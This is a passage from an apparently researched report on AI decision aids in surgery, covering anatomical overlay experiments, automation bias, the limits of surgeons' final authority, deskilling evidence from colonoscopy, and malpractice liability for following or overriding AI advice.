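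*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that used recordings of real injuries. The researchers randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five clips of keyhole bowel surgery with or without an overlay from EUREKA, a commercial system. Two clips showed an injury to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. One showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed similar operations without an injury. Surgeons could watch each clip only once, and had to click when they thought an injury had occurred and name the organ affected. They could also report an injury at the end.

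| Clip and result | Ordinary video | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation: named the injury | 22.7% | 40.0% |
| Ureter, routine operation: named it as it happened | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation: named the injury | 28.0% | 50.7% |
| Ureter, difficult operation: named it as it happened | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas: named the injury | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Pancreas: named it as it happened | 32.0% | 32.0% |
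| No injury, near ureter: reported none | 90.7% | 88.0% |
| No injury, near pancreas: reported none | 80.0% | 88.0% |

The overlay helped surgeons recognise the ureter injuries, and false alarms did not change significantly. This is unusually direct evidence because the surgeons who performed the routine operation had missed the injury, which the patient's doctors found two days later. If the surgeons had recognised it during the operation, they might have been able to repair it then.

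But about four in five surgeons with the overlay still missed each ureter injury as it happened. Most of those who recognised an injury did so later, when there were other clues. In the routine operation, one clue was urine leaking from the damaged stretch, which the software had not coloured. Ryu and colleagues cannot tell whether the overlay improved surgeons' understanding of the anatomy or just drew their eyes to that part of the screen. Surgeons may also have named the ureter because it was coloured, although that alone would probably have produced more false alarms in the clip where the ureter was unharmed.

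In all three injury clips, the software highlighted the kind of organ that was injured. No clip showed an injury to the bowel or a blood vessel while the ureter was coloured. In the older augmented-reality experiments that Hults and colleagues reviewed, surgeons guided by contours often missed a stray screw that was not part of the guidance. An overlay may help people notice problems with the structures it marks but make other problems easier to miss. Testing this would require clips of injuries to structures the overlay does not mark.

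Results for the pancreas depended on experience. Among surgeons without Japan's advanced certificate in keyhole surgery, 81.3% recognised the injury with the overlay and 63.3% without it. Among certified surgeons, the figures were 70.4% (19 of 27) with it and 84.6% (22 of 26) without it. The difference among certified surgeons was not statistically significant, and would have almost disappeared if three more of the 27 had recognised the injury. The overlay's effect differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, but the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. They suggest that colour might distract experts or interrupt their usual way of searching, but call this speculative.

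One of the ten authors works for Anaut, which makes EUREKA, and the lead author previously received research funding from the company. The employee took no part in the statistical analysis, and Anaut did not fund the study.

### Whether surgeons choose a different cut

Recognising anatomy helps the patient only if it leads to a better action. Sonoda and colleagues came closer to testing this with ten trainees, who had each done between 34 and 110 gallbladder removals. The trainees watched ten-second clips that ended just before the first cut and answered questions about where it would be safe to start. Each saw five cases with the overlay and five without.

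They chose correctly 58% of the time without the overlay and 90% with it. In a second task, identifying the surface of the gallbladder, their accuracy rose from 70% to 92%. The paper's discussion gives different figures, with rises from 64% to 90% and from 62% to 88%, so the gains are large but their exact size is uncertain.

The overlay draws the boundary that the guideline uses to separate safe from unsafe starting points, so the test partly measured whether trainees could read a boundary on the screen. That result is still useful, because unaided trainees often chose wrongly, but it is little evidence of what they would do if the boundary were in the wrong place. All the videos came from one hospital, and the researchers had excluded cases with moderate or severe inflammation.

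In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) asked 20 surgeons to mark where they would open the tissue above the pancreas during stomach cancer surgery. The surgeons had each assisted at about 100 such operations but had led a median of only three. They drew a line on a still picture from each of four cases, first without the AI overlay and then with it. Three experts who had not helped develop the software rated the lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal).

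The overlay cut the odds of an unsafe line, meaning one rated 1 or 2, to a quarter of what they were without it. If 40% of lines had been unsafe without the overlay, about 14% would have been unsafe with it. The average rating rose by 0.64 points. But the overlay always came second, so practice with the same case could account for some of the improvement.

In a separate task with other videos, surgeons found an important artery every time with or without the overlay, but they found it 9.5 seconds sooner on average with it. The software traced this artery poorly, with an intersection over union of 0.28, so a rough mark may be enough to show a surgeon where to look, though it would be a poor guide to exactly where to cut.

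Some evidence suggests that surgeons change their behaviour in real operations, but it comes from software that reviews videos afterwards. Cosma and colleagues report that 15 of 18 surgeons improved after three hospitals introduced a system that scored their critical views, though there was no comparison group. In a small randomised trial of coaching, surgeons who received AI-supported feedback achieved the critical view in 78% of operations, up from 11%. Surgeons can study feedback after an operation without a patient on the table, but it comes too late to stop them from cutting the wrong duct during that operation.

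### When the overlay is wrong

No published experiment appears to have deliberately shown surgeons wrong overlays and counted how often they followed them. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez discusses, radiologists saw planted errors, but they were reading still images, not choosing where to cut. Cosma and colleagues call for live studies that deliberately include a sample of the software's failures and measure how well surgeons recover from them.

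The experiments with trainees and stomach surgeons did not report separate results for cases in which the overlay was misleading, so their average gains cannot show whether surgeons use overlays selectively.

The pituitary study by Khan and colleagues is the nearest substitute, because it counted how often people did worse after seeing an imperfect outline. Six medical students, twelve trainees and six experts each outlined the sella on six pictures, then saw the software's outline and could change their own. The average Dice score rose from 0.71 to 0.78. Students improved on two-thirds of the pictures but did worse on 22.2%, while experts improved on about a third and did worse on 16.7%. The group that improved most often also did worse most often, which resembles the pattern of automation bias in the knee and aneurysm studies.

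A lower score does not prove that someone followed an AI mistake, because people can make an outline worse for other reasons. The published counts also conflict, since experts reportedly changed 14 of 36 outlines but their scores changed on 19.

Overlays do make serious mistakes in real operations. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, used a newer version of the software in live pituitary surgery. The surgeon reaches the gland by opening the sella, and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run on either side of it. In the first patient, the software marked part of the area over a carotid artery as sella, and so as safe to open. The patient came to no harm. The team then trained the software to mark the arteries as well, but in a later case its outlines of them were still only partly correct.

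Several precautions reduced the risk. The surgeon's main screen stayed unchanged, and the outlines appeared on a second monitor only when someone pressed a foot pedal. The team had practised on a simulator and learned the system's limits. They also routinely use image guidance and a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow, at this stage of the operation. They used the software as a teaching aid and did not base decisions on it, so the safe result does not show what would happen if a surgeon relied on the outlines.

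The display could also show a confidence figure, such as "Sella: 92%", which was the network's average probability across the area it had marked. This figure did not measure whether the outline was correct.

### What has reached live and emergency surgery

Use in live operations has so far mostly shown that the equipment works. The pituitary software ran in six of eight planned operations and failed to start in the other two. Its developers recorded no significant distraction to the surgeon. Japanese teams have displayed gallbladder landmarks during surgery in two series, one of 10 operations and one of 20. The gastrectomy overlay ran in 15 operations. Workload scores were low, but there was no comparison with surgery without the overlay. None of these studies randomly assigned patients to surgery with or without an overlay, and Cosma and colleagues found no such trial for gallbladder removal.

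None of the tests of surgeons' judgement described here took place during a live emergency operation. The experiments on bowel and stomach surgery used recordings of cancer operations. Endo and colleagues trained their gallbladder software on patients with little inflammation and left out those with severe inflammation or abnormal bile ducts. *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 article on surgical technology, points out that inflamed and scarred gallbladders account for most bile duct injuries, while nearly all the evidence comes from uninflamed ones.

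A few developers have started to work on harder cases. Cosma and colleagues describe software trained on 21 operations for acute gallbladder inflammation, which outlines scar tissue with a Dice score of 0.61. Another system, tested on 99 images from 20 patients, is meant to compensate for bleeding by generating an artificial image without the blood. Both projects measured how well the software marked tissue, but not whether it would help a surgeon operating on a bleeding, inflamed gallbladder cut in a safer place, or whether the surgeon would notice if it had coloured the wrong duct.

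## When the surgeon's final authority stops a wrong recommendation

When an overlay colours the wrong duct, or a calculator uses last month's blood results, the surgeon is usually the last person who can stop the mistake from reaching the patient. Most people who write about decision aids rely on this safeguard, with good reason, but it works only under certain conditions.

### The case for final authority, and what it assumes

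The surgeon has information that the aid lacks. They have examined the abdomen, seen the patient get worse over two hours, and read about the cancer that the model has no input for. A prediction alone also does not settle whether to operate. Leivaditis and colleagues point out that a 20% risk of death cannot show that an operation is wrong until somebody weighs it against the risk of not operating, the alternatives and what the patient wants.

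People and software also tend to fail in different ways. Sánchez writes that clinicians tire, get interrupted and settle on a diagnosis too early, while models go wrong when their data change or when they have learned a misleading shortcut. Because their errors differ, checking one against the other can catch mistakes. The surgeon also has to control the bleeding or repair the duct if the advice turns out badly, so it makes sense that the surgeon can refuse the step that would cause the harm.

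The surgeon's final authority can stop a wrong recommendation only if the surgeon has an independent view, can notice the error, has time to act on it and is free to refuse. Velicki and colleagues write that a clinician who must click "accept" without the time, information or authority to challenge the system is not exercising meaningful oversight. They want the clinical team to be "in command", which includes being able to carry on safely without the technology.

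Clinicians can easily lose their independent view once they see an AI's answer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Asking a colleague may not restore independence if the colleague hears the AI's answer first. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

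Clinicians cannot see some errors from the bedside. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning system, before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could reject a false alert, but they saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not detect the overall pattern, which a hospital has to find by testing.

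Surgeons can lose the freedom to refuse a recommendation even if their formal powers don't change. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, for legal reasons, they would follow up a finding they doubted. A hospital would similarly limit surgeons' freedom if it gave intensive care beds only to patients above a calculator's threshold, because a surgeon who disagreed with the estimate would have to argue for an exception.

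### How much the surgeon has to catch

A simple model separates the benefit of the aid from the benefit of the surgeon's authority:

team error = a × f + (1 − a) × m

Here *a* is the share of the aid's advice that is wrong, *f* is the chance that the final decision is wrong when the advice is wrong, and *m* is the chance that it is wrong when the advice is right. Suppose 8% of the advice is wrong, surgeons go wrong after 2% of right advice, and a surgeon working alone would be wrong 12% of the time. For 1,000 yes-or-no decisions:

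| Chance of error after wrong advice (f) | Errors after wrong advice | Errors after right advice | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10 | 18 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 72 | 18 | 9.0% |

In the last row, the surgeon stops only one wrong recommendation in ten, yet the team still makes fewer errors than the surgeon alone. A hospital that introduced this aid would see errors fall from 12% to 9% and might credit the surgeons' oversight, when the improvement came from the aid. Following every recommendation would lead to errors only 8% of the time. The surgeons' authority therefore did slightly more harm than good, because they stopped 8 wrong recommendations but rejected 18 right ones.

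If all errors are equally serious, final authority helps only when more than half of the surgeon's overrides are right. The knee and brain-tumour experiments both involved yes-or-no decisions, so this share can be calculated from their published counts. In the knee study by Wang and colleagues, clinicians' final answers differed from the AI's about 67 times per 1,000 readings and were right in about 61 of those cases, so final authority helped. In the brain-tumour study by Jin and colleagues, the answers neurosurgeons settled on before seeing any heat map differed from the AI's in 100 of 759 decisions and were right in only 42 of those, so final authority was slightly harmful.

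The first row of the table also optimistically assumes that surgeons are no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong than at other times. Suppose that, working alone, they would be wrong on 60% of the cases the aid gets wrong and on about 8% of the rest. Their overall error rate would still be 12%. But even if the wrong advice had no influence on them, *f* would be 60% and the team error 6.6%, not 2.8%.

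In both experiments, clinicians working without the AI made more errors on the cases that the AI got wrong. The knee clinicians were wrong on about 23% of the readings that the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right. For the neurosurgeons, the figures were 44% and 14%. Some cases are hard for everyone. Shared information can also mislead both the surgeon and the AI, as when a surgeon and a calculator use the same outdated blood result.

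The person using the aid can also cause their own errors to overlap with the software's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and software analysed the images they captured. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator, though these percentages are rough because there were only five patients. An operator who captures a poor view may misread it and also feed it to the software. The operators' recommendations on whether to take a biopsy did not improve with the AI (69.8% correct before and 69.2% after).

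### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

The most direct way to keep the surgeon's judgment independent is to require the surgeon to state it before seeing the AI's recommendation. The best evidence on this comes from clinicians outside surgery, and it shows a drawback as well as a benefit.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image. The other eight entered their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%, so answering first weakened the AI's influence.

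Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right 66% of the time after wrong advice, compared with 62% for the other radiologists, and 94% of the time after right advice, compared with 96%. These differences are small and uncertain. If they are real, committing first would reduce errors only when more than a third of the advice was wrong, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time.

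Those who committed first also rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers. These were about 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with the AI. A surgeon who has just written down a plan may defend it against a good correction. But the extra step took no more time overall, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. When a finding was life-threatening, the AI had little extra influence on the group that saw its output straight away, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder.

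A larger trial found no overall advantage in physicians answering before they consult the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to consult a version of GPT-4 on difficult written cases either from the start or after writing their own answers. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% for their own initial answers. That three-point difference could easily be chance. But the physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment.

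The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial provides better evidence about accepting good advice than about stopping bad advice. The physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had often drawn on them. A surgeon could then mistake their own opinion, repeated by the model, for an independent one. Sending the software only the patient's details, and comparing the two answers afterwards, would avoid this.

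### Using the aid as a second reader

An AI second reader shows its findings after the clinician's first assessment, mainly to catch what the clinician missed. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested this with 231 emergency department doctors in Türkiye. The doctors checked 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air around the lung that can quickly become fatal. They then saw the same images with the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

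Among the X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, doctors answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the alert, they ordered a scan in 211 of those cases (62.2%). In the other 128, they did not order a scan, although the alert was correct.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show the effect of wrong advice, since the researchers used only X-rays that the software had read correctly. The answer options were also confusing, and 30.2% of the response pairs were contradictory. Without those pairs, the rise in scans for subtle cases shrank from 35 to 19 percentage points.

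The design is still useful for surgery in one respect, because the alert led to another test instead of straight to treatment. A false alarm would have led to an unnecessary scan rather than an unnecessary operation. Similarly, a surgeon who disagrees with a risk calculator or a scan reader could repeat the examination or call a radiologist.

### Prompts to reconsider

Designers can also slow people down with "cognitive forcing", such as showing the AI's advice only on request or making the user wait while it loads. Fogliato and colleagues review experiments in which these methods reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but made decisions slower. Most participants in such experiments were not experts doing their own jobs.

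A prompt can be more specific than a delay. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model listed where its answers agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised both sets. Among physicians who had answered first, the scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These figures combine the effect of the prompt with that of the advice, so they do not establish that listing disagreements helped physicians reject errors.

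Asking doctors to think harder also has limits. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. A breast surgeon covering emergency bowel surgery may reconsider the advice and still not know it is wrong. A prompt with the phone number of an on-call bowel surgeon may help that surgeon more than a prompt to reconsider.

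### Withholding doubtful advice

If software could detect when its advice was likely to mislead, it could withhold that advice, an approach researchers call *selective prediction*. When Wang and colleagues estimated its benefit in the knee study, they assumed that clinicians would respond to a withheld answer as if they had never had an aid.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians, none recruited as surgeons. The clinicians treated written cases of acute breathing failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Each first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, and the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. These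 were the results for the predictions that the software would withhold:

| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the doubtful predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as those who saw the predictions, and significantly more than they had missed without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a patient might or might not have the condition when the AI deferred. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions left on the screen drew attention to the other diagnoses.

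The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise in missed treatments. But the test made the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. Real software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would still show some wrong ones.

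Experience with AI may help. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision aids before and by 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than physician assistants or nurse practitioners, so experience may not explain the difference.

In surgery, a missed treatment could mean failing to reoperate on a leaking join. Suppose software estimates a patient's risks of pneumonia, bleeding and a leak after a bowel operation, but withholds the estimate for a leak. The surgeon may then think about the two risks on the screen and forget the third. A blank space is probably the worst way to show a withheld estimate. A message such as "No reliable estimate for a leak: examine the patient" would at least keep the risk in view, although nobody has tested whether such wording would prevent missed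 treatments.

### Writing down disagreements

Leivaditis and colleagues want clinicians to record in the patient's notes when their final decision differs materially from the AI's recommendation, and why. This gives the next doctor useful information and makes an arbitrary override harder. It could also discourage justified overrides, because refusing the advice would take more work than accepting it. Asking clinicians for a short reason in both cases would be fairer.

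Li and Wang propose recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A department could then count how often the aid corrected its surgeons and how often it misled them. If it also followed the patients, it could estimate *a*, *f* and *m*. If it found 60 overrides in a year, 45 of them in patients whose later course supported the aid, it would have good reason to ask what its surgeons were reacting to. Outcomes are an imperfect guide, though, because the department cannot know what an operation would have done for a patient who did not have one.

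Records of this kind may reveal a failing AI aid, or a surgeon who accepts every recommendation, before the surgeon treats the next patient. They do not stop an error in the current case, and nobody has yet shown that they reduce wrong decisions.

### Matching scrutiny to influence

No surgical team could apply all of these designs to every output. The *Ethical Heart Team Framework*, which Leivaditis and colleagues published in September 2026, offers a way to choose by tying the amount of scrutiny to how much an aid influences the decision and how hard the result would be to undo. A heart team is the group of surgeons, cardiologists and others who jointly plan a heart patient's treatment.

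The software's actual influence matters, not its label. Software that officially only "supports" decisions has a great deal of influence if surgeons routinely defer to it, or if its output determines which patients the team discusses. A sophisticated model has less influence if surgeons form their own view and often disagree with it.

The advice passes through four gates:

1. *Applicability.* Is the model valid for this patient and this hospital?
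2. *Epistemic sufficiency.* Does the team know enough about the model's uncertainty, limits and known failures to rely on it?
3. *Equity and downstream consequence.* Could weaker performance in some groups wrongly deny a patient treatment?
4. *Human deliberation and patient alignment.* How does the advice fit the whole clinical picture, the alternatives and the patient's goals?

Disagreement at the fourth gate should be discussed, without automatic deference to either side. Routine testing and monitoring may be enough for low-risk automation. A model that influences the choice of treatment needs discussion among several specialists and a clear way to override it. For systems that could contribute to irreversible harm during an operation, the framework requires prospective evidence of safety, an immediate override and the ability to rescue the patient.

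The framework suits a planned meeting about a heart transplant better than a night on call, but a department can work through much of the first three gates in advance. For example, it can find out beforehand that a calculator performs poorly in patients over 85, so a surgeon who sees an 88-year-old only has to remember that. The fourth gate always needs the patient and the people present. Leivaditis and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual, and it has not yet been tested prospectively.

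### One emergency, at two speeds

Much depends on the time available, as an invented case shows. A 76-year-old man has a badly infected gallbladder and is getting worse despite antibiotics. The surgeon on call specialises in bowel surgery.

Twenty minutes before theatre, the surgeon writes down a 15% risk of death from removing the gallbladder, then opens the calculator, which gives 3%. The gap is large enough to investigate. The anaesthetist finds that the calculator has used the previous day's creatinine level, which has since doubled. With the new result, the estimate rises to 9%. A heart scan that evening also showed heart failure, which the calculator does not take into account.

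The surgeon now has reasons, rather than just a hunch, to plan for a risk above 9%. The team discusses draining the gallbladder through the skin as a safer first step, but nobody can do that until the morning, and the patient is unlikely to stay stable until then. The patient agrees to the operation. The surgeon books an intensive care bed and records both estimates with a line of explanation. Writing an estimate first, comparing it with the aid's and checking the inputs took six minutes.

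The tissue is swollen and bleeding slightly, and the overlay marks a narrow tube as the cystic duct. The tube is actually the main bile duct, and the surgeon already has the clip open around it.

During the operation, there is no time for a written judgement, a list of reasons or a review of the model's test results, and a warning across the middle of the screen could hide the tissue. The useful precautions are therefore the ones the team sets up beforehand. The team can keep the overlay off until the surgeon has named the structure aloud, so that the software provides a second reading, and agree to stop if the two disagree. If blood makes the picture unreliable, the software should mark the whole image as unread, because tissue whose outline has disappeared looks the same as safe tissue.

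None of this helps if the surgeon has also mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct. That is a realistic danger because the surgeon and the AI rely on the same misleading picture, and their agreement would only make the surgeon more confident. Different evidence could expose the mistake, for example from completing the critical view of safety or taking an X-ray with dye in the ducts.

Both take minutes rather than seconds, so the surgeon has to gain time. Unless the bleeding is severe, the surgeon does not have to close the clip immediately. They can press on the bleeding point, take the instrument away, call a colleague, or remove only part of the gallbladder and leave the dangerous area alone. Leivaditis and colleagues use *recoverability* to mean the operator's ability to recognise a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the harm becomes irreversible. A surgeon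 can sometimes remove a misplaced clip without lasting damage, but a cut bile duct needs repair.

### Whether surgeons lose the skill to object

A surgeon can use these precautions only if they can still recognise the anatomy and finish the operation without the aid. Regular use might weaken that ability. Velicki and colleagues say that nobody has established that this happens in cardiac surgery, and the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on live video.

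In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. According to Sánchez, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

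The study did not randomise patients, so those who had a colonoscopy without the software after it arrived may have differed from earlier patients in ways the records did not capture. The season and other changes at the centres may also have affected the results. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. With only three months of follow-up, the study cannot show whether any loss would last.

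A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

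| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had changed significantly, but the trial could have missed a modest loss. The experienced endoscopists' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also did not count small adenomas, which the Polish researchers had included.

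The two studies also tested different conditions, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the software. In that case, the Polish result could reflect a habit of waiting for the software's marks more than a loss of knowledge, though that habit would still be dangerous when the software fails.

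Learning with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), from a surgical department in Kraków, report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better-quality colonoscopies. They studied only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

In surgery, lost skill may matter most while the aid is working. Suppose an aid is unavailable in one operation out of 20, and lost skill raises the surgeon's unaided error rate from 12% to 18%. That adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the same loss of skill made surgeons miss half of the aid's mistakes instead of 12%, it would add 3 percentage points to the error rate in assisted operations.

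Velicki and colleagues recommend regularly testing surgeons' decisions and technique without AI. They also want simulations in which the navigation fails, the data are corrupt or the software gives a wrong prompt. These simulations let surgeons practise rejecting wrong advice, which a good aid would rarely give in ordinary work.

### The objection that overriding a better aid harms patients

A serious objection to final authority is that it may protect surgeons' habits even when this harms patients. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored at least as well as physicians who used it. In the X-ray experiment, the AI was 94% accurate,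 while the two groups of radiologists were 91% and 90% accurate. POTTER alone also predicted deaths and several complications better than surgeons who used it.

If the aid is right more often than the surgeon, each careless override exposes the patient to a worse decision. Leivaditis and colleagues accept this, and hold that repeatedly dismissing a well-tested system without good reason can be as irresponsible as following it blindly. Experience or seniority alone does not justify an override.

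The reply is that these studies tested the aid under conditions that favored it. Written cases contain facts that somebody has already selected as relevant, sorted and put into words. The physicians could not examine the patient, notice that a result belonged to someone else or ask whether the patient wanted an operation. A model that is accurate in one hospital may also be less accurate in another, as users of the Epic Sepsis Model discovered. And predicting deaths better than surgeons do does not establish that an aid chooses operations better.

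Both sides have a point, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of override. When a surgeon only needs a prediction, and the aid has done well in similar patients at the same hospital, the surgeon should start from its estimate and depart from it only for a specific reason, such as the heart failure that the calculator did not include. A feeling that 9% is too low is a weak reason, although it can justify checking the inputs. Whether to operate remains a choice for the patient and the surgeon, even if the estimate is perfect. A man can understand the risks correctly and still refuse an operation because he does not want to live with a stoma.

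The simple model also ignores that some errors are more serious than others. Suppose an AI that reads scans recommends against an urgent operation. If the surgeon wrongly overrides it, the patient may have an unnecessary incision, but if the surgeon wrongly accepts it, part of the patient's bowel may die. The surgeon could then reasonably override the recommendation even if most such overrides turned out to be unnecessary. The same reasoning does not justify overriding a correct warning against operating on a frail patient, because overriding is then the more dangerous mistake and can kill the patient.

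## Who answers for the decision in law and regulation

A surgeon who follows a wrong AI recommendation, or overrides a correct one, may later have to defend the decision in court. The court will consider whether the surgeon treated the patient with reasonable care, not whether giving surgeons final authority makes patients safer on average.

### Malpractice and the standard of care

A patient who sues for *malpractice*, or professional negligence, usually has to prove that the surgeon owed them a duty of care, fell below the *standard of care*, and harmed them by doing so. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) wrote the white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. They define the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty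 would provide in similar circumstances.

A bad outcome does not prove negligence. If competent surgeons would operate on a patient with a 5% risk of death, a surgeon who does so has not fallen below the standard of care just because the patient dies. Circumstances also matter, so a shortcut that would be careless in a clinic may be reasonable at night with a bleeding patient.

Courts have rarely applied these rules to AI. The Fulcrum's *AI and medical malpractice* quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, who calls the case law "very sparse". Lawyers therefore reason from older disputes over software and clinical guidelines, in which physicians have nearly always been held responsible for the harm.

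### When the surgeon follows wrong advice

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a surgeon who relies on a flawed recommendation can be negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the flaw. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, and judges have noted that doctors must verify critical information themselves.

Much therefore depends on why the advice was wrong. Suppose a calculator puts a patient's risk of death at 3% when it should be 9%. If it used the previous day's creatinine and showed the date on the screen, a careful surgeon could have caught the mistake. If a hidden programming error caused the mistake, the case against the surgeon would be weaker. If the developers had tested the calculator only on planned hernia repairs, a surgeon who used it for a trauma patient would be at fault for choosing it, even if the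 software worked as designed.

The patient must also show that the mistake caused the harm. If the surgeon would have operated the same way at 9%, the wrong figure probably made no difference.

Plausible errors are harder to judge. In the knee study, wrong advice misled even some specialists, so a surgeon could argue that competent colleagues would have made the same mistake. A court could reject that defence, because a mistake can be careless even if it is common.

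### When the surgeon rejects right advice

Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who settles on a first reading of the anatomy, dismisses a correct AI finding that contradicts it, and cuts the main bile duct. A court would probably ask how the surgeon responded to the disagreement. Stopping to complete the critical view of safety would be easier to defend than carrying on.

Surgeons can generally still meet the standard of care without using AI, but that may change. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025), in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, expect opaque tools to become part of the legal standard if they clearly benefit surgical patients. They argue that during an operation a surgeon needs to know that such a tool works as promised, but may not need to understand its reasoning. No gallbladder overlay has yet met that condition.

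Liability rules also affect how surgeons respond to AI advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, point out that physicians protected from liability when they use AI are more likely to rely on it, even when its advice is surprising. Physicians who risk liability whenever they depart from standard practice are likely to reject surprising advice, even when it is right.

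In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested how potential jurors might react by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's advice had harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected it. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions, so a trial might turn out differently.

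### What developers and hospitals answer for

Hashimoto and colleagues divide the risks of surgical AI between the system, its user and the institution that deploys it. More than one party can be liable for the same injury:

| Party | Possible grounds for liability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defective design, poor testing, failure to warn of known limits | The developer knows that a calculator is unreliable in patients over 85 but does not tell users |
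| Hospital | Adopting an unsuitable tool, or failing to monitor, update or withdraw it | A calculator becomes less accurate over two years and nobody checks |
| Surgeon | Using the tool on the wrong patient, or following advice that a prudent surgeon would question | The surgeon accepts an estimate based on an obviously wrong blood result |

Developers may use supply contracts to disclaim liability or to require the hospital to cover their losses, so the party that made the mistake may not be the one that pays.

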